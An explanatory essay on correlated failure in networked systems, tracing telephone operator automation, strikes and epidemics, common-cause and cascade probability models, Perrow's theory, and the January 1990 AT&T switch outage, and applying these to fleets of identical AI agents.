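# Correlated failure after human operators are removed from networked systems

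## How telephone networks replaced their operators

A correlated failure is a group of failures that happen together more often than they would if each had a separate cause. Networks become more exposed to correlated failure when many copies of a single automatic system take over work that many people used to do, because a fault in one copy is usually present in all the others. People fail too, but they differ from one another, and they can often notice a problem and try something else. The question of what is lost when copies of one system replace many people now arises with AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions with little human intervention. Telephone companies faced an older form of this question when they replaced the operators who connected calls, a change that took most of a century.

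### From the switchboard to the signalling network

The first telephone exchange in the United States opened in New Haven, Connecticut, in 1878. Each subscriber's line ended at a switchboard in the exchange, where an operator connected calls by hand, plugging a cord into the socket of the line the caller wanted. In a large city, one call usually needed two operators. When a lamp lit up, the "A" operator took the caller's instructions and passed the call to a "B" operator, who rang the other telephone and completed the connection. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) cites peak rates of 200 to 300 calls an hour for an "A" operator and 800 to 1,000 for a "B" operator. The 1920 census counted nearly 215,000 telephone workers with a known occupation. Operators made up 65% of them, and most operators were young women.

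Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical alternative to operators in 1889. In later versions, the caller turned a dial, and each turn sent electrical pulses down the line. The pulses moved a chain of selectors at the exchange until they reached the line being called. Some small independent companies bought the system, but AT&T, the parent of the Bell System and the dominant American telephone company, kept its manual switchboards. According to the Richmond Fed, Bell managers thought operators gave the service a flexibility and intelligence that no machine could match. When Bell bought a competitor that already had dial service, it often replaced the automatic equipment with switchboards, according to Telephone Collectors International, a collectors' society.

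In 1917, AT&T's engineers began recommending dial exchanges for local calls in large cities, which they expected to cut the need for operators by 70 to 80%. The company's first dial service began in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) reports from company records that dial equipment served 32% of Bell telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The telephone industry still employed nearly 190,000 operators in 1930, more than in 1920, because the network was growing so fast. The last manual exchange in the Bell System, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed in June 1978.

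Costs explain much of the delay. An exchange with N subscribers has N(N−1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers make more than a billion. Each new subscriber added N more possible connections, operators had more positions to learn, and calls passed through more operators. The cost of manual service therefore rose faster than the number of subscribers, which made dial equipment attractive in a big city but hardly worth buying in a village. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities that Feigenbaum and Gross studied had at least some dial service, compared with 7% of those outside the largest 500.

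The other obstacle was that AT&T had built nearly everything else around operators, including handsets, directories, billing, buildings, and even telephone numbers. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but they couldn't enter a name on a dial that had only numbers. AT&T had to print letters beside the numbers so that people could dial the start of the exchange's name. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that AT&T had reason to automate quickly even as a regulated monopoly, because regulators set its prices in a way that rewarded spending on equipment. They add that state-run services abroad were about as slow. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and retired its last manual one in 1976. Australia's transition lasted from 1912 to 1991.

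Dial exchanges at first handled only local calls. Customers in Englewood, New Jersey, began dialling their own long-distance calls in 1951, and the rest of the country followed over the next decades. In 1965 the Bell System opened a computer-controlled exchange in Succasunna, New Jersey. A stored program determined how the switch treated each call, and engineers could change every switch of the same type by distributing a new version.

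Telephone companies next changed how switches sent messages to one another. Until then, a switch had passed the called number to the next switch as pulses or tones, on the circuit that would carry the voices. In 1976 AT&T began moving these messages to a separate data network, called the signalling network, and in the 1980s telephone companies began to adopt a common standard for such networks, Signalling System 7 (SS7). Calls connected faster and tied up fewer circuits. The signalling network also linked the switches' computers directly, and in January 1990 a software fault caused failures to spread over those links through AT&T's long-distance service.

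### What operators did besides connecting calls

A 1917 AT&T list of operators' duties includes quoting rates, looking up numbers, giving information and "trouble work". "Intercept" operators dealt with wrong numbers, broken connections and faulty lines. Long-distance operators built up a connection through one exchange after another. The "A" operator monitored the calls she had set up, timed them and wrote the billing tickets. In each of these jobs, the operator came across faults in the course of her work because dead lines and misrouted calls reached her.

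Dial equipment took over connecting calls. Operators kept some of their other tasks for decades, but much of the rest fell to network staff, the technicians and managers who watch, repair and reroute a network whose routine work is automatic.

| Task of the switchboard operator | Who or what took it over |
|---|---|
| Connecting local calls | Automatic switches |
| Timing calls and writing tickets | Other workers at first, later recording equipment |
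| Finding another route for a long-distance call | Operators until direct dialling; then switches, following routes that engineers had set, with network staff changing them in unusual conditions |
| Noticing faults | Alarms and test equipment, with technicians to interpret them |
| Helping callers in trouble | A smaller group of operators |
| Emergency calls | Operators, and later the staff of emergency call centres |
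| Judging which calls mattered most in a shortage | Network staff, who could favour certain lines but could not ask a caller what the call was about |

Employment figures fit this division. Feigenbaum and Gross found that in cities of up to 100,000 people, the change to dial cut the number of operators by nearly half and total telephone employment by about 30%. The number of clerks and mechanics rose, as did the number of managers and quality inspectors, though from a low base. The operators who stayed were older on average, probably because the remaining calls were harder.

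Telephone companies made two staffing changes that are easily confused. The first took switchboard operators out of call handling. This process ended in 1978 in the Bell System, and it increased the need for technicians to look after the new machines. The second took technicians out of the buildings that housed the equipment. Small rural dial offices had long run without resident staff, but the practice spread once switches were computers that could report their own faults over a data line. From the 1970s, Bell companies gathered maintenance staff into control centres, each responsible for many switches, and left more of the buildings unstaffed for part or all of the day.

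Removing operators and removing on-site technicians have different consequences in an outage. A company without operators cannot connect calls by hand, but a technician beside a switch can hear that it has stopped and begin to repair it. If the technicians are gone too, staff learn of the trouble only if the alarm reaches them, and somebody has to drive to the site if remote repair fails. A 1930s dial exchange with mechanics on every shift had removed its operators but kept its technicians.

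### When operators failed together

The thousands of operators who ran the manual network could fail together, so their mistakes did not simply average out. They sat side by side in crowded rooms, belonged to the same unions and worked for the same employer. On several occasions large numbers of them stopped work at once.

In the autumn of 1918, influenza kept many telephone operators away from work at the same time. In Jacksonville, Florida, 64 of Southern Bell's 191 operators were sick on 7 October, and 95 were absent three days later, according to the Associated Press (2018). The epidemic also increased calls over the same days, because families with a sick member telephoned more. A Bell advertisement in Philadelphia, reproduced in the forum post *The 1918 Spanish Flu*, gave the number of absentees there as 800, or 27% of the force. The city's health director issued an order allowing the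 company to cut off people who made unnecessary calls, and it disconnected about 1,000 customers. In one New Zealand office, 35 of 80 telephone attendants were away on a single day in November, according to a newspaper report in the archive Papers Past, and former attendants came back to help.

It is harder to establish how much service was lost than how many people were ill. *Chiffon Veils to Stop Influenza*, a press report of 15 October in Utah Digital Newspapers, gave the company's figure that 20% of operators in New York were ill. Korn Ferry's *Number Please*, an article in the consultancy's magazine, reports that more than 2,000 operators, a third of the force, were ill during the month, and that the company cut service by 15% and pay-phone use by half. If those numbers are roughly right, the company lost a smaller share of its service than of its operators. Everywhere, managers asked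 the public to make only urgent calls, and operators worked through the calls that remained. AT&T did not yet have a dial exchange of its own, so the epidemic can't be used to compare manual and automatic service inside the Bell System.

*The Telephone Strike* (Hunter, 1919) reports that some 8,000 operators walked out on 15 April 1919 in every New England state except Connecticut, stopping telephone service for six days apart from a few emergency calls for police and fire. Hunter wrote for a radical union's magazine, but the office of Calvin Coolidge, the governor of Massachusetts, who had little sympathy for the strikers, also described a "complete tie-up" (*Telephone Strike Statement*, 1919, held by the Coolidge Foundation). The federal government had controlled the telephones since the war, and on the fourth day Coolidge asked the postmaster general, Albert Burleson, to let the state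 take over the service (*Telegram to Albert Burleson*, 1919).

The company offered replacements for the strikers $8 a day, and students from Harvard and Smith College, society women and some Red Cross branches came forward. They could not keep the system working, according to *Telephone Operators Strike* on the history site Mass Moments. Neither Hunter nor Mass Moments mentions a dial exchange that stayed open. Independent companies had run Strowger equipment in Fall River and New Bedford in 1904, but AT&T's first dial service was still seven months away.

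Mass Moments also credits the strike with persuading the company to depend less on operators. The strike can only be part of the explanation, because AT&T's engineers had recommended dial exchanges two years earlier, with the "labor problem" among their reasons, but it may well have strengthened their case. New England's operators struck again in 1923 and lost. During that strike, *Phone Girls in Grim Fight Against the Bell Combine* (Simons, 1923), published in a partisan paper, reported that the company was already installing automatic telephones.

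A strike in 1947 allowed a comparison between manual and automatic telephone service. On 7 April nearly 340,000 telephone workers across the United States, including operators and maintenance staff, stopped work. According to a press caption from that week in the archive Calisphere (1947), the first day's losses were 80% of long-distance calls, most of which still needed an operator, and less than a quarter of local service. The magazine Time described rural and suburban users of manual telephones as "thoroughly muzzled". In New York City the strike cut off only about a tenth of users. Automatic telephones worked "almost perfectly" throughout, according to a report from New York in the Grey River Argus, *U.S. Phone Strikes Settled After Three Weeks' Stoppage* (1947), while long-distance service had recovered to 40% of normal by 1 May.

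The dial exchanges thus did not fail when the operators did, which is the best evidence that automation removed a real weakness. New England kept 99.7% of its normal service in 1947, but the contrast with the shutdown of 1919 can't simply be credited to dial equipment, because according to *Time* most telephone workers there did not belong to the striking unions. The dial equipment also ran with reduced maintenance for only a few weeks. *Telephone Strike in Full Swing* (1947), a Levin Chronicle report from the second day of the strike, predicted that dial service would hold unless equipment broke down for lack of upkeep, and a strike of several months would have tested that much harder.

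Manual telephone service also held up better than one might expect during the 1947 strike. Dial equipment had served 60% of Bell telephones in 1940, but wartime limits on copper then halted new installations, so perhaps a third or more of telephones were still manual in 1947. Even so, less than a quarter of local service stopped. In some states few people struck, and elsewhere supervisors and other managers staffed as many switchboards as they could, taking emergency calls first. In flooded parts of Michigan, the company and the union quickly agreed to restore emergency service.

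Such substitutes could not always keep up. In another strike of the 1940s, a dispute over the pay of only 8,000 equipment installers paralysed long-distance service in 44 states, presumably because operators would not cross the picket lines. Time reported that the executives and clerks who took their places "fell hopelessly behind the blinking lights". In April 1968 managers again worked the switchboards in 40 states and promised good service, according to The Press, *Phone Strike Still On* (1968). Direct dialling was well established by then, so far fewer calls needed an operator.

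### Four terms, with telephone examples

In a common-mode failure, several components fail from the same cause. The 1919 walkout was a common-mode failure because a single decision to strike emptied switchboards across five states. The equivalent in an automated network is a fault in a program that every switch runs.

In a cascade, by contrast, the failure of one component causes the failure of the next. Suppose a cable between two cities breaks and the switches reroute its calls. If the extra calls overload the second route, they move to a third and may overload it too, even though neither route was faulty. A cascade can also combine with a shared fault, as in AT&T's 1990 outage, when switches with the same software fault triggered it in one another.

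Coupling is how quickly and rigidly one part of a system affects another. Jacksonville's telephone exchange in 1918 was loosely coupled to the sickness among its operators. They dropped out over several days, callers could wait, and the manager had time to put appeals in the newspapers. Two switches on a signalling network are tightly coupled, because a message from one can change what the other does in a fraction of a second, before anyone has seen it.

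A fallback is any other way of keeping a service going when its normal system fails. Telegrams were one in 1947, when telegraph business rose by 50 to 80% in most of the struck cities. The supervisors at the switchboards were a manual fallback, in which people take over work normally done by an automatic system or, in this case, by other people. This was possible only because there were still working switchboards and people who knew how to use them. A dial exchange kept neither for its local calls. The changeover to dial took two or three years to prepare, but workers cut the wires to the old boards and connected the new equipment in a few minutes. Going back would have meant finding boards, directories and trained operators again, and enough of them to serve many more telephones than the old operators ever had.

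## How to calculate the chance of failing together

Suppose a network has two control units, either of which can run it alone. Each fails when needed with probability 0.01. If the failures are independent, both units fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one time in 10,000. A third unit would lower that to one in a million.

Multiplying in this way assumes that the two units fail independently. In general, the chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails times the chance that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. If the failures are independent, the second number is still 0.01. If the second unit is an exact copy and contains the fault that stopped the first, that number may be close to 1, and the backup adds almost nothing. On an ordinary day in 1919, one operator's absence told a telephone manager in Boston little about whether her neighbour would come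 to work, but on 15 April, the first day of the strike, he could be nearly certain that the neighbour would be absent too.

### A share of failures with a common cause

The simplest correction is the beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers developed in the 1970s. It divides each unit's failures into those that affect only that unit and those whose cause stops every unit in the group. If Q is the total probability that a unit fails and β is the fraction of its failures that have a shared cause, then Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ.

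If Q is again 0.01 and β is 0.1, the common cause occurs with probability 0.001, and each unit fails separately with probability 0.009. Both units fail if the common cause occurs or if two separate failures coincide. The second has probability 0.009² = 0.000081, so the total is about 0.00108, nearly eleven times the 0.0001 expected if the failures were independent.

More than 90% of that risk comes from the common cause, so the usual ways of improving reliability do little to reduce it. If engineers made separate failures ten times rarer, the joint probability would fall by only about 7%. Halving β would cut it by 45%. A third identical unit would barely help, because adding units cannot reduce the risk below βQ, which is 0.001 here.

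Common causes are often human errors made before the failure. Watson and Edwards (1979) studied common-cause failures in the nuclear, aviation and chemical industries and found that mistakes in design and maintenance were the main causes. If two pumps have the same design and the same crew services them from the same manual, wear and bad luck may affect them separately, but a mistake in the design or the manual can disable both.

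The value of 0.1 is illustrative, and it is high for American reactors. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives a general figure of about 0.02 for a pair of similar components, based on operating experience from 1997 to 2015, down from 0.04 for 1991 to 2005. Strictly, these numbers are "alpha factors", the share of failure events in which a given number of components fail together, but for a pair they play nearly the same role as β. With a value of 0.02, the probability that the two control units fail together is 0.0003, three times what it would be if they failed independently.

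The error from assuming independence grows with the number of backups. For three components, Ma and Kvarfordt put the share of failure events that disable all three at about 0.005. Three units that each fail with probability 0.01 would then all fail about once in 20,000 demands, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the chance of total failure by a factor of three for two units and about fifty for three.

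The beta-factor model, unlike alpha factors, cannot represent a cause that disables two units out of three. America's nuclear regulator, the NRC, notes in its handbook for risk analysts that plant operators have mostly replaced the beta-factor model for this reason, although it remains useful where data are scarce.

A single figure also hides large differences between kinds of equipment. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* that the starting estimates for strainers, which filter debris out of a plant's water, are two to three times the general figure, while those for pumps and generators are 40 to 70% below it. Seaweed can clog several strainers at once when they draw from the same body of water.

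Physical separation appears to help even when the equipment is similar. In a preliminary review, the NRC found that only about 10% of recorded common-cause events involved similar components in different reactors at the same site. It now advises analysts to multiply the usual parameters by 0.1 when they model failures across reactors. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the database was organised by reactor, which makes a failure shared by two reactors easy to miss.

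Wyman and Johnson point out in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* that hardware failures with a shared cause are often spread over time. If corrosion has weakened four valves, one will usually leak first, and technicians can then inspect the other three. Copies of a program may not give this early warning, because identical software in identical backup systems can fail in all of them at the same moment.

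### Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

One remedy is to replace identical copies with programs written to the same specification by several teams that don't consult one another. The system then follows the majority of the programs' outputs. In a 1985 NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, Eckhardt and Lee showed why such programs should still be expected to fail together.

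Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write for a specification. For each input, let θ be the share of those programs that would get it wrong. On an easy input θ is zero, and on a confusing one it might be 0.5. Now choose two programs at random and give both the same input. Because the choices are independent, the chance that both fail on that input is θ × θ. To find the overall chance, average θ² over the inputs that the system meets in use. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so:

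P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the chance that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and it can't be negative. On average, two programs chosen this way therefore fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and they match that prediction only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee thought that unlikely in most applications.

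They illustrated the result with coins. Suppose each of two coins lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25, because they are tossed under the same condition, even though neither coin affects the other.

The gap is much wider when difficult inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of inputs each cause half of all programs to fail, and the other 99% cause no failures.

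- The average failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.
- Independence predicts a joint probability of 0.005² = 0.000025.
- The true joint probability is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, a hundred times higher.

If the first program fails, the input must be a difficult one, and the second program fails on half of those. Two copies of the same program would fail together with probability 0.005, so in this example developing a second program only halves the risk.

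The benefit of a third or fourth program depends on how the system uses the outputs. If one correct output is enough, as it might be when staff can easily recognise a wrong answer, each new program halves the risk again. Under majority voting, extra programs do not reduce the risk in this example, because the majority is as likely to be wrong as right on a difficult input.

Eckhardt and Lee also tried a less severe distribution, in which no input caused more than 10% of programs to fail and the average failure rate was about 0.0002. Five programs with majority voting were then about a hundred times more reliable than one. If failures had been independent, they would have been more than 100,000 times more reliable. Reducing the failure probability below one in a billion required seventeen programs, compared with five if failures were independent. Other examples included inputs on which more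 than half of all programs fail, and on those inputs adding programs to the vote makes a wrong majority more likely. One such system was most reliable with seven programs and became slightly less reliable with more.

Redundancy still improved reliability in most of their examples, so the model is much more a reason to distrust calculations that assume independence than to give up backups. Experiments support its central prediction, that separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Programs by human programmers did so in a well-known 1986 study, and programs by AI coding agents did so when Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated it in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*.

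Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. For programs written by methods A and B, each input has two difficulties, θ for A and θ for B. The probability that a program from each method fails on the same input is the product of the two average difficulties plus the *covariance* of the difficulties, which measures whether the same inputs are difficult for both methods. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose that programs from method A can fail only on a particular 1% of inputs, and programs from method B only on a different 1%. A program from each would then never fail together, which is better than independence. Littlewood derived a similar result for hardware that operates in varying environments in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*.

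It is hard to find two methods whose weak points are known to differ. Littlewood and Miller showed that different development decisions are likely to lead to different behaviour, but they found no simple rule for the best mix in systems that need two correct versions out of three. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs' remaining faults more alike.

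### The worst day for a hundred agents

A company that replaces its staff with 100 AI agents would probably measure how often an agent fails, but that figure doesn't measure whether agents fail together. If each agent fails on 1% of days, the company should expect an average of one failure a day, however correlated the failures are. The four arrangements below share that average to within a fraction of a percent.

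| Arrangement of the 100 agents | Chance that 10 or more fail on a given day | Chance that all 100 fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Less than 1 in 10 million | Effectively zero |
| Ten groups of ten, identical within each group | 9.6% | Effectively zero |
| A shared fault causes a tenth of each agent's failures (β = 0.1) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| All identical and exposed to the same conditions | 1% | 1% |

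The more correlated the failures are, the more the number of agents that fail each day varies. For n agents that each fail with probability p, with a correlation of ρ between any two, the variance of that number is np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. With 100 agents and p = 0.01, the variance rises from 0.99 when ρ is zero to 99 when ρ is one. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, rises from about one agent to about ten.

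The average correlation between pairs, ρ, is not enough to predict the worst day. It is almost the same for the ten groups (0.09) and the β = 0.1 arrangement (0.10). The ten groups lose ten agents about every tenth day and practically never lose all of them. The β = 0.1 arrangement runs smoothly for years but fails totally about once in 1,000 days. A manager might well prefer the ten groups, because their frequent small failures give staff practice without stopping the whole service.

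The difference matters most when a company decides how much manual fallback to keep. Suppose it keeps enough people to do the work of five agents. If the agents fail independently, more than five fail on the same day about once in five years. If they are identical and exposed to the same conditions, they all fail together three or four times a year, and each time the work of 95 agents goes undone.

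However, even identical agents can fail at different times. A hundred copies of a program with the same rare fault will fail separately if they work on unrelated inputs and the trigger reaches each one at a different time. They will fail together if the trigger reaches them all at once, as can happen with a software update, a date, a message sent to every copy or a storm that puts the whole network into an unusual state. A company can reduce the risk by changing the agents or by changing what reaches them at the same time. One easy way to do the latter is to install an update on five agents first and wait before updating the rest.

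### When each failure causes others

The models so far describe failures with a shared cause. In a cascade, failures cause other failures, and the important quantity is R, the average number of further failures that each one triggers. Epidemiologists use the same measure for infections.

If R is below one, each round of failures is on average smaller than the last, and the cascade dies out. The expected total from a single initial failure is 1/(1 − R), which is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If R is above one, the rounds tend to grow until the cascade runs out of components or something stops it.

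Suppose a switch sends faulty messages to 20 others when it fails. If each message has a 4% chance of disabling its recipient, R is 20 × 0.04 = 0.8, and an incident causes about five failures on average. If the chance doubles to 8%, R is 1.6, and a local fault can spread across the network. In a very large network, the tenth round alone would average about 110 failures. About a third of the cascades with R = 1.6 would still die out by chance, usually within the first few rounds, so a network could survive several small incidents while it was well above the threshold.

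Shared software raises R because every neighbour has the same weakness. If only five of the 20 neighbours ran the vulnerable program, the 8% chance would give an R of 0.4. So a mixture of software can contain a cascade even when it can't prevent the first failure.

R changes during a real incident. It rises when traffic from failed cables moves onto the remaining ones, because each new failure adds to their load. It falls when few working components are left to fail, or when staff disconnect part of the network. Staff are more likely to manage this when rounds are longer. They have more than a week to find the cause if ten rounds take a day each, but ten one-second rounds end before anyone has read the first alarm.

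### Perrow's normal accidents

Speed and lack of slack are half of a general theory of accidents that the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but an indicator on the control panel made it appear shut. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling. Each fault was fairly ordinary. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that some systems are built so that ordinary faults will eventually combine in ways nobody foresaw.

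The interactions in such systems are *complex*, meaning that parts affect one another along paths that the designers did not intend and the operators can't easily see. The systems are also tightly coupled, so a disturbance spreads before people have worked out what is happening, and there are few substitutes for a part that fails. Perrow put nuclear plants in this category. A dam is tightly coupled but has simpler interactions. A university has many unexpected interactions but is loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely stops teaching in another. Perrow called an accident "normal" if it follows from the structure of the system, whether or not such accidents are frequent.

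Two of Perrow's arguments are relevant to automated networks. He thought that safety devices could themselves cause accidents, because each one adds connections and makes the system harder to understand. The probability models omit this risk and count a backup only as one more chance of success. He also argued that tight coupling requires central control and fixed procedures, since there is no time to debate, while complex interactions require people on the spot who are free to improvise. He doubted that an organisation could do both well.

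On this view, replacing staff with AI agents could increase both complexity and coupling. Agents that act on one another's outputs create interactions that no designer planned, and they can act faster than people can follow. But an agent might reduce complexity in practice if it could trace interactions that human operators miss. The theory provides no way to predict which effect would be larger.

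Critics raised a similar complaint about the theory as a whole. Perrow placed industries on his chart by judgement, without a scale for complexity or coupling, so two experts can disagree about where a system belongs. Long periods without an accident do not count against the theory, because Perrow predicted only that one would happen eventually. After an accident, an investigator can nearly always find an interaction that nobody had expected. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 2001 that the theory applied to few real accidents, and that poor management explained even Three Mile Island better.

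Researchers at Berkeley, by contrast, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which seemed both complex and tightly coupled, and found very good safety records. Carrier crews followed a strict hierarchy in routine work but let the person with the most relevant knowledge take over in a crisis, which is close to the combination Perrow had doubted. His defenders replied that a few good decades prove little about very rare events. No test has settled the dispute, and Perrow's theory is more useful for finding questions to ask about a network than for predicting its failure rate. Richard Kuhn, for instance, used it in the 1990s to interpret American telephone outages.

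### The missing numbers for AI agents

To apply any of these models to AI agents, an analyst needs β, the distribution of θ, or R. Eckhardt and Lee lacked good evidence for θ even in ordinary software and had to invent their distributions. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models, but they decline to put a probability on the worst outcomes. Nobody has the records needed to estimate these parameters with any confidence for agents in working infrastructure.

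Estimating the chance of failing together requires a lot of data, as the nuclear industry's experience shows. The industry has collected reports of common-cause failures for decades, using standard definitions and a dedicated database, yet Ma and colleagues describe the estimates as increasingly difficult. The number of recorded events fell from 164 in the five years 1997–2001 to 13 in the four years 2017–2020, which is good news for reactors but leaves analysts with little data. In the 2024 fiscal year, the NRC asked the Idaho National Laboratory to explore whether such estimates were possible for digital control systems, and the work was unfinished when Ma and colleagues wrote.

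Running more copies of an agent does not reduce the number of days needed to estimate how often they all fail together. If no joint failure has occurred in n days, and the days are independent, a common statistical rule puts the upper limit on its daily probability at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To show that all the agents fail together on fewer than one day in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 days without such a failure, or more than eight years. A hundred agents running for 30 days provide 3,000 agent-days of evidence about individual failures but only 30 days of evidence about joint failures, which can't exclude a total failure once every ten days. Developers are likely to replace the model long before eight years pass, and evidence from the old model may not apply to the new one.

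Laboratory tests can find shared weaknesses much sooner, because researchers can give many agents the same difficult inputs and count how often they fail together. The count gives an estimate of θ for the tested inputs. To calculate the probability of agents failing together in a working network, an analyst must also know how often such inputs arise there, and the least data is available on the rare conditions that cause most agents to fail.

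## Software faults that spread through telephone networks, 1990 to 1998

After several large outages, engineers worked out in detail how telephone switches had failed together, though nobody had calculated beforehand how likely this was. The best documented outage began on 15 January 1990, a public holiday, when about half the calls on AT&T's long-distance network failed over nine hours. Local networks in several American cities failed in June and July 1991, and an AT&T data network failed in April 1998.

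### The AT&T outage of January 1990

AT&T's long-distance network ran on 114 computerised switches of a model called 4ESS. Each switch had a processor that handled its connection to the signalling network and kept a list of which other switches were working, and a second one that could take over if the first stopped. In mid-December 1989, AT&T installed new software in all 114 switches so that they could reach a backup signalling network more quickly when the main one had trouble.

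AT&T described what followed in a technical report, which Kemp (1990), in *AT&T Crash Statement*, passed on to an online telecommunications forum. The failure developed in five steps:

1. At about 2:30 p.m. a switch in New York had a minor hardware problem and began a routine recovery, which takes four to six seconds. It stopped accepting new calls and sent messages to that effect to the switches connected to it. They marked it as out of service.
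2. After recovering, the New York switch began sending out calls again. When the first call message reached a connected switch, the processor there started updating its list to show that New York was back.
3. A software flaw left that processor vulnerable for several seconds. If two call messages from New York arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other, they damaged some of its data, and the processor went out of service to restart.
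4. The duplicate processor took over. A second pair of closely spaced messages then disabled it in the same way, and the switch lost its connection to the signalling network.
5. When that switch recovered, it began sending out calls itself, which exposed the switches connected to it to the same sequence.

The duplicate processors gave little protection because they ran the same program and received the same messages. In beta-factor terms, nearly all the risk from this fault was common to both processors.

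In the previous software, a recovering switch sent a message that it was working again, and the other switches double-checked. In the new software, the other switches treated a recovering switch's first call message as the sign of recovery. This was faster, but they now updated their lists just as the calls delayed by the recovery started to arrive. Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, explained the change in the trade magazine *Telephony*, in an article that Neumann circulated online (*Cause of AT&T network failure*, 1990).

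Burke (1995), in *All Circuits are Busy Now*, a student paper from California Polytechnic State University, gives an outline of the faulty code. In simplified form, it worked like this:

```
while messages are waiting:
    choose by type of message:
        call message:
            if the list shows the sending switch as out of service:
                if the write buffer is empty:
                    send an update: "in service"
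                else:
                    break
            process the message and set up pointers to its data
            (end of this case)
    work on the message's optional data
```

The write buffer holds pending updates to the list. When the first call message came from New York, the buffer was empty, so the program sent the update and processed the message normally. If a second message came before the update had gone through, the list still showed New York as out of service but the buffer was no longer empty, so the program reached the "break" statement.

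The programmer evidently expected "break" to end only the test of the buffer, so that the program would then process the message. But the program was written in C, where "break" ends the whole surrounding set of cases. The program therefore skipped the step that set up the pointers, which record where in memory a message's data belong. It went straight to the last line and wrote over other information.

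*TCAT Application to AT&T Phone System Crash*, a note from a vendor of testing tools, also traces the failure to an elementary error in C. According to the note, AT&T would have found the error if its tests had exercised every branch of the program. That claim may be overstated, since a tester would have had to send two messages almost simultaneously and then notice the damaged data. AT&T said it had tested the software rigorously but could not have predicted this combination of events.

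The failure required two nearly simultaneous messages, so it was very sensitive to traffic. Suppose a recovering switch sends another switch five call messages a second at random moments, and the receiving processor is vulnerable for four seconds. About 20 messages arrive, and each has roughly a 5% chance of being followed by another within a hundredth of a second, so there is one dangerous pair on average. At half that rate, ten messages arrive with a 2.5% chance each, and the average falls to a quarter of a pair. Halving the traffic therefore cuts the average number of dangerous pairs by three-quarters, which could be enough to make a cascade die out.

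### Disagreements about the trigger and the number of calls

AT&T attributed the first recovery to a hardware problem, which Seese placed in the equipment connecting the New York switch to its trunk lines. Burke instead describes a routine self-test that showed the switch nearing its load limit. AT&T's version is more likely, because the company had the records and reported that traffic was lighter than on a normal Monday. A hacker also told reporters that he and some friends had been inside the New York switch at the time. Neumann noted that AT&T was certain of its explanation, and the company's engineers could reproduce the failure on test equipment.

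Estimates of the number of blocked calls vary much more. In the New York Times article *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption*, Sims (1990) reports AT&T's figures of 148 million calls dialled that day and 83 million completed, which leaves 65 million uncompleted. The National Research Council's *The Unpredictable Certainty* (1997) also gives 65 million, while Burke gives more than 50 million. Schneider, Bellovin and Inouye give only 5 million in *Critical Infrastructures You Can Trust*, which is hard to reconcile with AT&T's totals.

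The 65 million figure counts attempts, so it overstates the number of people who couldn't get through. Burke puts an ordinary day's traffic at about 115 million calls. If that is right, 148 million attempts on a quiet holiday suggest that many callers dialled repeatedly. Some of the 65 million would also have failed on any other day, because the line was busy or nobody answered.

### How AT&T recovered

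Network managers at AT&T's operations centre in Bedminster, New Jersey, saw warnings spread across a wall of 72 screens. They tried the standard procedures for restoring the signalling network, which had always been enough before but were not this time. The company wrote that it knew very early on that it had a problem it had never seen before.

Engineers from Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, soon joined from Illinois, Ohio and New Jersey. None of them knew about the misplaced "break". They studied the pattern of error messages, watched the signalling messages between switches, and examined individual switches to infer what was happening. They then suspended signalling on the backup links, so fewer messages reached the vulnerable processors. The network stabilised, and at 11:30 p.m. the engineers cleared the last affected link.

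The time of day probably helped too. Burke writes that the network stabilised once its load was low enough, and traffic would have been falling late on a holiday evening anyway. It is impossible to say how much of the recovery was due to the engineers, but their method did address the right weakness, and the failures had continued all afternoon.

On Tuesday AT&T removed the December update from the switches and returned to the previous program. Its engineers found the faulty lines and reproduced the failure in a laboratory only after the rollback. They then corrected the program, tested it and restored the backup links. To get the network working, AT&T had temporarily given up the backup links and the software for reaching them faster, both of which were intended to make the network more reliable. The company's chairman, Robert Allen, acknowledged that the flaw appeared to lie in a feature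 designed as a backup, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Reaches Out to Public and Apologizes for Breakdown* (1990).

Some calls may have gone through because they used older technology. Wohlstetter, in *Gigabits, Gateways, and Gatekeepers*, states that traffic on Signalling System 6, the predecessor of SS7, survived. This is consistent with the flaw being in the processor that handled SS7 messages, and it would help explain why about half the calls still went through. If so, mixed software limited the cascade.

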